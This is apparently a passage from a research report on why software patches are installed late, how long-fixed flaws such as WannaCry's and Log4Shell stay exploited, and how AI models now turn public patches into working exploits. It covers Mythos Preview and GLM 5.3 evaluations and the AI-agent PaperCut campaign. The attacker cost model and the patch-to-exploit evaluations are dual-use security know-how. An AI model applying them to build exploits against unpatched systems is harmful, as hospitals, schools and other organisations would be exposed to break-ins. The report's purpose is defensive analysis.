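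Programs on ordinary laptops can also miss out on all this. Attackers exploited a different WinRAR flaw two years before the one described earlier. Qualys found that organisations took an average of 137 days from disclosure to fix it, and about 15% of the vulnerable systems were still unpatched after a year. The laptops were probably receiving Windows updates within weeks. The most likely reason for the difference is that WinRAR does not update itself.

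Even when many machines are patched quickly, some take much longer. For SpoolFool, a flaw in the part of Windows that handles printing, the median time to fix was 13 days but the average was 62. Qualys attributes such gaps to forgotten servers, laptops that are rarely on the company's network and equipment that staff set up without telling the IT department.

Qualys also calculated the effect of this kind of tail for Follina, a flaw that let attackers run programs through a malicious Word document. The average affected organisation had about 400 vulnerable machines and had fixed more than half of them by the 23rd day after disclosure. But about 70% of the exposure, measured by adding up the days each machine stayed vulnerable after disclosure, came after day 23. About 15 machines were still vulnerable a year later.

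Automatic updates also depend on the maker continuing to supply them, which fails for old phones and many household devices.

### Why organisations patch late

In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues studied patching delays at an Australian state health agency and the American multinational that patched the operating systems on the agency's 1,500 servers. Eight teams from the two organisations met every fortnight to plan the work. The researchers analysed more than four years of the teams' records, up to May 2021, and sat in on 66 meetings.

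The agency expected to test a patch by the second week after its release and install it by the fourth. Of the 189 finished tasks whose timing the researchers could judge, 132 (70%) were late. Each task was an entry in the teams' tracking spreadsheet. A patch that caused no trouble may never have needed an entry, so the share of all patches that were late was probably lower. But the researchers left out 36 unfinished tasks because they had no end date, and some of the worst delays may be among those.

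More than half of the delays (54%) occurred during installation, 15% during testing, and another 15% during checks afterwards that everything still worked. The researchers counted 417 causes across the 132 tasks, because most delays had several. The most common was poor coordination, at 24.9%, followed by people failing to supply information that others needed, at 16.8%.

Downtime often caused trouble, because installing a patch usually means restarting the server, and the hospitals using it had to agree to a time. In May 2019 a team noticed that one server's patching slot, from midnight to 3 a.m., clashed with its nightly backup, and proposed moving the slot to the early morning. Five weeks later, the people who had to approve the change still had not answered. That November, a ban on changes to one hospital's systems forced the team to move its patching dates. Rearranging schedules like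 this took 15 to 20 hours a month.

Testing was slow because patches depend on other software. A new version of one program may not work with an old version of another, and the oldest systems often supported critical medical services. Faulty patches also slowed testing, because staff could spend a long time looking for their own mistakes before realising that the patch was the cause. Testing tasks that ran late overran by 3.6 months on average.

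It was often unclear who was responsible for the next step. Staff did not always know whom to contact when an installation failed, and some requests got lost in crowded inboxes. Replacing an outdated browser on a group of servers was supposed to take one week but took 11 months, partly because the team was waiting for someone to approve a price quotation.

The teams also had no shared online record of their servers and which patches each one had, so they had to ask colleagues for the details and wait for a reply before planning an installation. An organisation without such a record can't patch machines it has forgotten about or measure how many of its machines are patched late.

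This evidence comes from one pair of organisations in one sector, and the split between client and contractor probably made coordination harder than usual. But Rickard Carlsson, Detectify's chief executive, described similar obstacles to Zorz when explaining the poor record of public bodies. He said a security team may know exactly what needs to change, but another department may own the system, or the service may be hard to take offline.

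Better tools could help with some of this, but researchers have focused most on an earlier stage of patching. *Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 72 studies and found that the largest group of proposed solutions, 38.9%, dealt with finding flaws and deciding which to fix first. Most of the delays in the Australian records came later, at installation. Only about a fifth of the solutions had undergone rigorous testing in industry.

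AI could plausibly take over much of the testing and scheduling. It would help less when the delay comes from waiting for a hospital to agree to take its records system offline.

### The fear of a bad update

Administrators delay some patches deliberately. Li and Paxson estimate that about 5% of security fixes introduce a new error, so an administrator who installs hundreds of patches a year will encounter some of these errors. Dissanayake and colleagues cite an early survey of 50 administrators in which 70% avoided installing patches because of problems with testing them and reporting faults afterwards. Administrators also have an incentive to wait, because a patch that brings down a hospital's records is quickly traced to whoever installed it, while leaving a flaw open for another month usually has no visible consequence.

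The most expensive example so far is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike makes software that monitors computers for signs of attack, and it sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already installed it could not start normally, and staff had to repair a large number of them by hand, one at a time.

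The update contained new data for recognising attacks, not a patch, and CrowdStrike sent it to all its customers at the same time. Customers could choose to run an older version of the program, but this setting did not apply to the data, so even those who had chosen an older version received the faulty file. Administrators could still reasonably take the incident as a warning about any update that installs itself everywhere at once.

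That failure is a much better argument for short delays than for long ones. A customer able to hold the update back for two hours would have avoided it completely. Serious faults tend to show up soon after release, because somebody else has installed the update first, so most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first hours or days, while the risk of attack keeps adding up for as long as the machine is unpatched. Some faults appear only with an unusual combination of software, and the Australian teams sometimes watched a server for weeks before they were satisfied. Such faults can justify extra care with particular machines, but they don't explain why 9% of cases are still open after a year.

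If everybody waited to install an update, nobody would discover its faults. Large software makers therefore release an update to a small share of machines first and continue only if those machines keep working. An organisation can do the same with its own computers if it knows which ones it has.

### Whether deadlines help

The US government has tried to speed up patching by setting deadlines for federal civilian agencies. Under the 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue, most deadlines were between 14 and 21 days, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), a report on the Taiwanese site iThome. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* noted.

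The evidence that deadlines work is only suggestive. In Qualys' data, the share of cases still open after 28 days fell from 44.6% in 2022 to 27.0% in 2024. The catalogue may have helped organisations decide what to patch first as they got used to it. But most of Qualys' customers are not federal agencies and were free to ignore the deadlines, and the mix of customers and flaws also changed over those years. In 2025, when the amount of work increased greatly, the share rose again to 35.0%, even though the same directive was in force.

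The directive that replaced it in June 2026 responds to both problems. Besides the factors mentioned earlier, agencies now consider whether an exploit would give attackers full or partial control. The three-day deadline, which CISA set partly because AI is making attackers faster, applies only to the most serious combinations of these factors. Agencies have two weeks to fix many other flaws and up to two months for less serious ones, according to Satter (2026) in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*.

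Three days is very short by ordinary standards. More than half of organisations could not patch critical flaws within 72 hours, according to an industry report cited in a 2020 review by Dissanayake and colleagues. CISA's rule is easier to meet because an agency can also comply by switching the machine off or disconnecting it from the internet. That protects the agency but may interrupt a service, and the flaw remains if the machine goes back online unpatched.

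Agencies are already working to the new timetable. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reports that in late October CISA told them to patch critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, within days because attackers were exploiting them. But agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt the full system. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules. It is too early to know how many agencies will patch within three days, or what they will neglect in order to do so.

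Agencies will have to neglect some flaws, and the directive lets them leave the least urgent ones until they next upgrade the system. CISA (2026) described the directive's purpose as fixing high-risk flaws quickly while deferring action on the others. This is a sensible use of limited staff as long as the flaws remain correctly ranked. But a flaw that nobody is exploiting today can be added to the KEV catalogue next year, and it will then be open on every machine whose owner chose to wait.

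## Attacks on flaws that were fixed long before

Attackers often keep using a flaw after most people have fixed it, which is why the machines that remain unpatched can do real harm. In 2017 the National Health Service (NHS) in England suffered its largest cyber attack up to then, through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. In 2025 an investigation found intruders using a flaw whose fix dated from 2021.

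### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them. It was also a worm, so it could spread between computers without anyone opening a file. On 12 May 2017 it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), in which the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined the effects on the NHS.

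Microsoft had released a fix in March. NHS Digital, which ran the service's national computer systems, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, to install it. Between the two alerts, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a working exploit for the flaw, so WannaCry's makers did not have to write one.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their computers. The other 46 avoided infection but still lost services, for example because they shut down their own systems as a precaution or relied on records held by an infected trust. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

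Five hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients lost an urgent referral for possible cancer. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, and none paid the ransom. By October 2017 the NHS had not calculated what the attack cost it. Sinterhauf and colleagues put the worldwide damage at over $4 billion.

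The attack could have done more damage, but that evening a security researcher activated a kill switch that stopped WannaCry from locking any more machines. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east, and NHS England believes this was because the worm reached them earlier in the day. Over the next four months, machines at another 92 NHS organisations contacted the web address that served as the switch. Some of these contacts may have been security checks, but any others came from infected machines that would have been locked without the switch.

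Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and the March fix would have protected them. Only about 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped releasing fixes. These included some MRI scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. Trusts could also have kept the worm out by changing their firewall settings, even if they had not patched.

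Nobody at national level knew which trusts had acted on the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. Patching sped up after the attack, and by Sunday evening 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches. Some of these practices may have installed them earlier, but IT suppliers patched the others over the weekend.

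Sinterhauf and colleagues report that, despite all this publicity, 20% of organisations were still vulnerable six months after the flaw became public, around four months after WannaCry.

### Log4Shell

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programmers use to record what a program does. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other products, so many organisations didn't know whether they had it, whereas NHS trusts could at least tell which of their computers ran Windows. An attacker could use the flaw to take control of a machine without a password, and it received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

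An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, and the maintainers released a fix the next day, according to *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government had set up to study major cyber incidents. Within two hours of the flaw becoming public, one company saw a surge in scanning for vulnerable machines. Five days later, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second, though it was hard to tell attackers from researchers testing for the flaw. Researchers also found other flaws in Log4j, so the maintainers released three more versions before the end of December.

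There was no list of the products that contained Log4j, so each organisation had to search for it. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person.

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". But it found that attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It was less confident in this second finding, because many organisations kept no record of such attacks and few had to report them.

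The forecast that the flaw would persist looks right so far. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) counted nearly 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025 from Maven Central, the archive of Java components. About 13% of them, or 40 million, were versions with the flaw. The share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India. The number of vulnerable programs is probably far below 40 million, because one project can download the same component many times and not every download is installed.

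Sonatype, which sells tools for managing such components, mostly blames habit. Developers set a version number once and copy the settings into their next project. Others never choose Log4j themselves but get an old version through another component that depends on it.

These downloads undermine the assumption behind survival curves that the number of vulnerable machines can only fall, which holds because each curve follows a fixed group. If developers keep building the flaw into new programs after the fix is released, the total number of vulnerable copies may level off or even rise.

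Fewer figures exist for programs in use. In late 2024, Contrast Security found vulnerable versions of Log4j in 12% of Java applications, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. Attackers or researchers probed some of these applications more than 4,000 times a month.

The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) describes an attack on a Russian software developer that exploited an old, unpatched copy of vCenter. In June 2025 the developer called in the security company Kaspersky, which found that a group known as BO Team had spent months in its network. The group, which analysts believe to be Ukrainian, got in by other means and then used Log4Shell to take over the vCenter server, which managed the company's virtual machines. It compromised every part of the company's IT systems and stole confidential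 information. It also reached the server that signs the company's software as genuine, which could have let it send malware to customers, although there is no confirmation that it did.

The server that BO Team took over was inside the company's network, where administrators may feel less urgency about patching. An attacker who gets into the network another way can still reach such machines.

*Пятилетняя дыра открыла хакеру доступ к серверам с 6,8 миллиона документов* (Antipov, October 2026) reported that an intruder had used a five-year-old flaw, apparently Log4Shell, to reach servers holding 6.8 million documents. Investigators had not found signs of mass copying.

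### How old the exploited flaws are

Attackers now get into organisations mainly through unpatched flaws, according to Verizon's 2026 data, reported in Le Monde Informatique's *Les failles non corrigées deviennent le principal vecteur d'attaque*. Of the flaws that attackers targeted most in 2025, 32% were at least ten years old and nearly 40% affected devices that their makers no longer supported, according to a ranking by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, reported in Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*.

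React2Shell, a flaw in a popular tool for building websites, topped the ranking even though it became public only in December 2025. Cisco Talos reported that flaws from 2017 and 2021 (Log4Shell) came next, and that a flaw in Adobe ColdFusion, another product for building websites, ranked seventh even though its fix was ten years old.

Log4Shell was new in December 2021, and attacks that month alone were enough to put it on CISA's list of the flaws that attackers routinely exploited that year. Four years later, it was still near the top of Talos's ranking. Talos concluded that attackers now care less about a flaw's age than about how exposed and exploitable it is, and how close it gets them to the systems that control access.

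A ranking of the most targeted flaws measures how often attackers try to exploit each flaw, which can be very different from how often they succeed. A program can try a ten-year-old exploit on every machine it finds, even if almost none of them are vulnerable. Such rankings therefore probably exaggerate the damage from old flaws.

VulnCheck's figures avoid this problem by counting each flaw once. The company keeps its own list of exploited flaws, separate from CISA's KEV catalogue. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) recorded 884 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in 2025. The table shows how long each had been public by then.

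| Time since the flaw became public | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (exploited by the day of publication) | 256 | 29% |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 | 9% |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 | 26% |
| 1 to 2 years | 92 | 10% |
| 2 to 4 years | 117 | 13% |
| More than 4 years | 111 | 13% |

Even perfect patching would have come too late for the earliest victims of the 256 flaws in the first row. But 62% of all the flaws in the table had been public for more than a month, and about a quarter for more than two years.

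The flaws' true ages at first attack are probably somewhat lower, because VulnCheck added new sources of evidence during 2025, and some of these may have revealed attacks that had already been going on for years against old flaws.

### Why rare targets are still worth attacking

If only one machine in 100,000 still has a flaw, looking for that machine may seem like a waste of time. Whether it is depends mainly on the cost of checking each machine. Suppose an attacker checks A machines at a cost of k each. A share S of them is vulnerable, each break-in is worth v, and a working exploit costs C. The attacker's profit is

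A(Sv − k) − C

Suppose a break-in is worth $500. If checking each machine by hand costs $20, the search is profitable only when more than 4% of the machines are vulnerable. If a program can check a machine for a hundredth of a cent, the search breaks even when one machine in five million is vulnerable.

Whether an attack is profitable depends on the cost of the exploit. Suppose 100 out of ten million machines are vulnerable, checking all ten million costs $1,000, and the break-ins bring in $50,000. An attacker who got the exploit for free makes $49,000, while one who spent $50,000 building it loses $1,000.

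These prices are invented, but for many old flaws both costs are close to zero. Someone has often already published a working exploit, and attackers can scan from hijacked machines, such as old routers, instead of paying for computers. One security company told the Cyber Safety Review Board that attackers were using networks of hijacked machines to find Log4Shell targets automatically. Once a scanning program includes an exploit, leaving it in costs almost nothing, so it is worth keeping even if it works only occasionally.

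An attacker who wants to get into a particular organisation doesn't need many vulnerable machines. BO Team needed only one unpatched server at the company it was targeting.

### The small share of flaws that attackers use

Attackers never use most flaws. By mid-November 2026, the public catalogue had gained more than twice as many flaws as in all of 2025, but the share that attackers exploited was still near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 1.3% of the flaws that AI discovered, about the same share as for flaws found by other methods, according to *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*.

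This is a good reason not to measure danger by the size of a backlog. If an organisation has 1,000 typical open flaws, attackers use about 14 of them.

It is less reassuring about machines that stay unpatched for a long time. The Qualys figures, in which 9% of cases were still open after a year, cover only flaws in the KEV catalogue, all of which attackers had already used. The 1.4% is also a share of flaws rather than victims, and WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers through the flaws in one part of Windows. If the share holds steady while the total number of flaws doubles, attackers are using twice as many.

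Counting exploited flaws soon after they are published also misses later attacks. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited 422 of the roughly 40,000 flaws with 2025 catalogue numbers, or about 1%. That share will rise as attackers exploit more of them. In 2025, VulnCheck found the first evidence of attacks on 320 flaws that had been public for more than a year.

Whether the share will stay low depends on why it is low now. It may be low because most flaws are of no use to attackers. Sonatype describes a flaw in commons-lang, a very common Java component, that lets an attacker crash a program. Developers downloaded vulnerable versions more than 155 million times in the months after the July 2025 fix. But crashing a program seldom earns an attacker money, so cheaper exploits would not make a flaw like this much more attractive.

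The other possibility is that many flaws would be useful to attackers, but exploits for them have taken too much work to build. Java4Shell, a flaw in the software that runs Java programs, may be an example. Its finders used it to take over two common business applications without a password. But it is hard to reproduce, and *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdSec had seen no mass exploitation by 30 November 2026, 13 days after the fix. If exploits became easier to build, mass exploitation could begin while many machines are still unpatched.

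Condon and colleagues' data offer some support for the view that most flaws are of little use to attackers. By the end of 2025, 26% of that year's flaws had public exploit code or details, but attackers had used only 1% of the year's flaws. Even if every flaw they used was among that 26%, they left about 96% of that group unused, although someone had already done some of the work needed to exploit those flaws.

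But public exploit code may not save an attacker much work, so its existence doesn't show that an attack would have taken little work. More than 98% of the exploits that VulnCheck tracked in 2025 were demonstrations, which often work only under particular conditions, and only 248 of the year's flaws had an exploit ready for use in attacks. VulnCheck tries to exclude fakes, but it found a growing number of AI-written exploits that do not work.

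A more informative comparison would be between flaws that have a reliable exploit and similar flaws that don't. It should count only attacks that began after the exploit became available, because people often write reliable exploits for flaws that attackers are already using.

Attackers may also need only a limited number of flaws. A ransomware gang with a few good exploits may already have as many victims as it can handle, because it has to break into each network, find valuable data and negotiate a payment. In that case, cheaper exploits alone would have little effect until the rest of the work became cheaper too.

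Cisco Talos found in 2025 that AI was helping attackers produce exploits faster, yet the share held steady in 2026. This is weak evidence that the effort of producing exploits was not the main obstacle. But AI found so many new flaws in 2026 that the mix changed a great deal, and the many new flaws that nobody attacks could hide a rise in attacks on older ones.

Researchers could avoid this problem by following a fixed group of flaws. For example, they could take every flaw published in 2022 that attackers had not used by the end of 2025, and count how many are first exploited in each later year. If attackers had left these flaws alone because exploits cost too much, that number should rise as exploits get cheaper, even after allowing for better detection. It should stay low if most of the flaws are of no use to attackers.

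A quicker test would be to pay skilled teams to build an exploit, under controlled conditions, for each flaw in a random sample of those that nobody is known to have exploited. The teams would record the cost, whether the exploit worked and how much access it gave. The sample has to be random because researchers usually choose flaws that already look dangerous, and those are a poor guide to the other 98% or so.

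## The race between exploit and patch

An unpatched machine is in danger only once somebody has a working exploit. If exploits become easier to develop, attackers might use flaws that were not worth the effort before, and they might attack sooner, while most machines are still unpatched. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, built a simple mathematical model of the second effect at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They estimated the share of machines that attackers could break into on each day after a flaw becomes public, then changed the inputs to see which advances in AI would matter most.

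### Three delays

Somebody has to write the patch. For this step Lohn and Jackson used Li and Paxson's data, in which maintainers had already fixed about 78% of flaws by the day the public learned of them. They modelled only the other 22%. The share of these flaws that have a patch by day t is

W(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57)

This is a Weibull distribution, a common formula for waiting times. The 18.2 is in days and sets the overall pace, and the 0.57 sets the shape. If the shape were 1, an unpatched flaw would have the same chance of getting a patch every day. Because it is below 1, that chance shrinks over time, so flaws that developers don't fix early tend to stay unpatched for a long time. Half of the flaws have a patch by about day 10, but the slow ones raise the average to 29 days.

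Owners then have to install the patch. Lohn and Jackson used the simplest survival curve described earlier, with a half-life of 100 days taken from Nappa and colleagues' study of desktop programs. On that curve, the average wait is 144 days.

Meanwhile, someone may be writing an exploit. The share of flaws that have one by day t is

E(t) = 0.135 t^0.349 e^(−0.00079t)

The factor t^0.349 rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The last factor keeps the total below 100%, because some flaws never get an exploit. Lohn and Jackson took the numbers from a study of ExploitDB, a public collection of exploits. They ignored the time an attacker needs to put a finished exploit to use, because that can already be very short.

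A machine is exploitable if it is unpatched and an exploit exists, so they multiplied the two shares. In this table, the exploitable shares for days 55 and 365 match their published figures, and the other figures follow from their formulas.

| Days since disclosure | Flaws with an exploit | Machines unpatched | Machines exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.5% | 98.6% | 26.1% |
| 30 | 43.2% | 89.6% | 38.7% |
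| 55 | 52.3% | 78.5% | 41.1% |
| 180 | 71.7% | 36.3% | 26.0% |
| 365 | 79.3% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

Exposure peaks on day 55. Until then, new exploits appear faster than owners install patches. After that, most exploits that will ever exist are already available, and patching gradually removes their targets.

### Checking the figures

The 78.5% still unpatched on day 55 combines two groups. For 15% of the flaws, nobody has written a patch yet. In another 63% of cases, a patch exists but the owner has not installed it.

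The second number takes some work, because patches come out on different days and owners can start installing only after that. If installing a patch takes s days, someone must have written it by day t − s for the machine to have it on day t. The share of machines patched by day t is therefore

P(t) = ∫₀ᵗ W(t − s) × (1/144) e^(−s/144) ds

W(t − s) is the chance that the patch came out early enough. The rest of the expression is the chance, called a density, that installing it takes almost exactly s days.

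The equation printed in the paper has 1 − e^(−s/144), the chance that installing takes s days or less, where the density belongs. That version counts the same machines repeatedly and gives about 5, or 500%, for day 55, but a share cannot exceed 100%. The mistake is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the calculation, because the correct form reproduces both published results, 41% and 8.5%, and the paper's text also describes combining densities.

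### If exploits were instant

If AI could write an exploit for every flaw on the day the flaw became public, every unpatched machine would be exploitable, and the exploitable share on day 55 would rise from 41.1% to 78.5%. The table shows how much two improvements in defence would lower that share.

| Exploitable on day 55 | Exploits at the old pace | Instant exploits |
|---|---|---|
| No change in patching | 41.1% | 78.5% |
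| Developers write patches instantly | 35.7% | 68.3% |
| Owners install patches five times faster | 19.5% | 37.2% |

Faster installation helps much more than faster patch writing because installation takes most of the time. On average, a machine waits 29 days for a patch to be written and another 144 for its owner to install it. Writing patches instantly would save 29 days, while installing them five times faster would save 115. For the 78% of flaws that already have a patch at disclosure, faster writing saves no time. If those flaws are included, instant patch writing lowers the share of machines exposed on day 55 only from about 71% to 68%.

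Lohn and Jackson concluded that AI that writes exploits would help attackers more than AI that writes patches would help defenders, and that installing patches faster could matter more than either. Even if exploits were available instantly, installing patches five times faster would leave fewer machines exploitable on day 55 than if exploit development and patch installation both continued at their old pace.

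That comparison makes faster installation look better than it is, though, because faster installation shortens the exposure but can't prevent a very bad first week. On day 7, with instant exploits and installation five times faster, about 93% of machines would be exploitable, against 26% at the old pace. By then, most of the flaws in the model still have no patch, and few owners have installed the patches that exist.

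### Limits of the model

The percentages are less reliable than the ranking, and the height of the exploit curve is especially doubtful. Lohn and Jackson compared the curve with the records of a private developer who had written 160 exploits, and the timing matched well. But they had to choose a number for the flaws the developer had passed over, and they chose the one that fitted best. The match is therefore good evidence of how long exploits take, but it doesn't show how many flaws get one. Their formula peaks at about 80% of flaws. Condon and colleagues found that only 26% of the flaws published in 2025 had public exploit code or details by the end of that year, so 41% is probably far too high for a typical flaw. The formula also starts to fall after about day 442, although exploits do not disappear, so it doesn't describe what happens after the first year or so.

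The installation curve has the opposite fault, because under it every machine eventually gets the patch. If 15% of machines never got it, the exploitable share on day 55 would rise only to 43%, but the share after a year would rise from 8.5% to 19%.

Newer data support the ranking itself. In Qualys' figures for 2025, organisations closed half of their cases within about 17 days, much faster than 100 days. But the slow cases raise the average to roughly two months, even without counting anything after the first year. That is still well above the 29 days for writing a patch.

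Lohn and Jackson also treated the stages as independent. They acknowledged that flaws which are quick to exploit may also be quick to patch, which would make the real exposure lower. The stages are also connected in a way that helps attackers, because a published patch shows where the mistake was and so makes the exploit easier to write. Most flaws have a patch at disclosure, so attackers can start from the patch.

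### What Claude could do with a patch

Scarce experts used to need a long time to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixed, and defenders used that time to install the patch. WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. In 2020, the security company Mandiant analysed 25 patched flaws and found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites these cases as background to two tests of Anthropic's own models.

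The first test used 18 security fixes to the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. For each fix, the AI models received the code change, the name of the affected component, the severity rating, and copies of the software before and after the fix. They had no official description of the flaw and no internet access. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally limit such work in its public models.

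Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, worked out how to trigger 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes and 13 of them within 40 minutes. Triggering a flaw only makes the program crash, so the researchers asked for exploits that would take control. Mythos Preview produced eight, the first in just under an hour and all of them within about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws but produced only two exploits, and two other models produced one each.

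Mozilla published the fix behind the fastest exploit 18 days before releasing the Firefox version that contained it. The median wait for all 18 fixes was 19 days. Xiao and colleagues picked Firefox partly because its automatic updates make it close to the best case for defenders.

The second test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows. The models had to compare the finished programs from before and after each fix, though they could also read Microsoft's public description of the flaw. The 21 flaws were all in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview triggered 18 within six hours for about $2,200. It turned eight into complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced a complete exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close several times.

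Xiao and colleagues compared these times with the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates an organisation's computers in stages. The service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled computers, and it forces a restart only on day 11. By their account, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of the computers received the update.

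The results are better evidence about speed than about how many machines are in danger. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript component on its own, so an attacker would still have to get past the rest of the browser's defences. The Windows exploits give full control to someone who already has a limited account, so they help an intruder who has already got in some other way. The times are the best of three attempts for each flaw.

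In both of the tests Xiao and colleagues ran, Mythos Preview produced exploits for fewer than half of the fixes, and it used a test environment that specialists had built. Their claim that a lone operator with no specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon therefore goes somewhat beyond what they found.

Even so, the change from Lohn and Jackson's exploit curve is large. Eight out of 18 is 44%, which their formula does not reach until about day 32. Under their installation curve, 95% of machines are still unpatched a week after a patch comes out. Combining this with their exploit curve gives about 25% of machines exploitable at that point. If 44% of flaws had an exploit from the first day, the figure would be 42%.

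By day 32 the old curve would have caught up. So if AI only speeds up the writing of exploits that people would have written anyway, most of the extra danger falls in the first month, and owners who patch late are not much worse off than before. If AI also writes exploits for flaws that nobody would have bothered with, the extra danger lasts for as long as the machines stay unpatched.

One result suggests that the second possibility is real. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one that Microsoft had put in its lowest category. One exploit is limited evidence, but organisations use ratings like these to decide which patches can wait, and the ratings reflect what human researchers find difficult.

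### GLM 5.3 and Firefox

Anthropic gave only chosen partners access to Mythos Preview, so an ordinary attacker could not have repeated these tests in June. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it is also strong at building complete exploits. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the research group Epoch AI then tested the model independently.

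Epoch chose a more realistic target, the complete Firefox browser. Mozilla puts security fixes into its public code before releasing the version that contains them, and labels them as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version was released, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then worked alone, recognising which changes were about security and choosing which flaws to use.

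For each of the six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, GLM 5.3 built a web page that could steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it, without a click or a download. Epoch's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,000 of computing per version. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

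The $1,000 is the cost of one more exploit once the preparation is done. Epoch spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. A criminal would need only some of that, but the first exploit would still cost much more than $1,000. Because the preparation is paid for only once, somebody who attacks every new version of Firefox can spread the expense over many exploits, unlike somebody who wants to break into a single organisation.

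The public fixes were not always enough to build an attack. All the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with an unpublished flaw that got past one of the browser's protections. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

Epoch also spent about $100,000 on attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. Ament and colleagues rightly caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have done better. But the failure shows that a browser's other defences can make a large difference, even when the attacker has the same AI model and a similar budget.

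Epoch's experiment differs from the cases in earlier sections because updating promptly would not have protected anyone. The fix was already in the public code, but users had no new version to install, and only Mozilla could have shortened the wait. The survival curves leave out this period because they start when users can get the patch.

### The PaperCut attacks

Both tests took place in laboratories. The closest real case so far involves PaperCut, a program that schools and businesses use to manage printing. PaperCut published an advisory about new flaws on 27 August 2026. GreyNoise, a security company that was already watching one of the attacker's servers, reconstructed what happened next.

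The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started work on the afternoon of 31 August by downloading the advisory and copies of PaperCut from before and after the patch. The first break-in came just under four hours later, at an organisation in Australia. The next morning, hundreds of AI agents launched the main campaign. They ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, operated through Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents. They broke into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the systems belonged to schools, universities and other educational bodies.

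An organisation that patched within three days of the advisory would have been safe, but a week would have been too late. In Qualys' data for 2025, 68% of cases were still open a week after CISA listed the flaw.

GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the Windows network at only 12 of the victims, but the attacker had not yet followed up most of the break-ins, so this is not a success rate. At those 12, gaining full control took between five minutes and two and a half hours. Some of them had left flaws from 2021 unpatched on other machines, which made the takeover easier. In at least one case, a Cloudflare web firewall stopped the attack.

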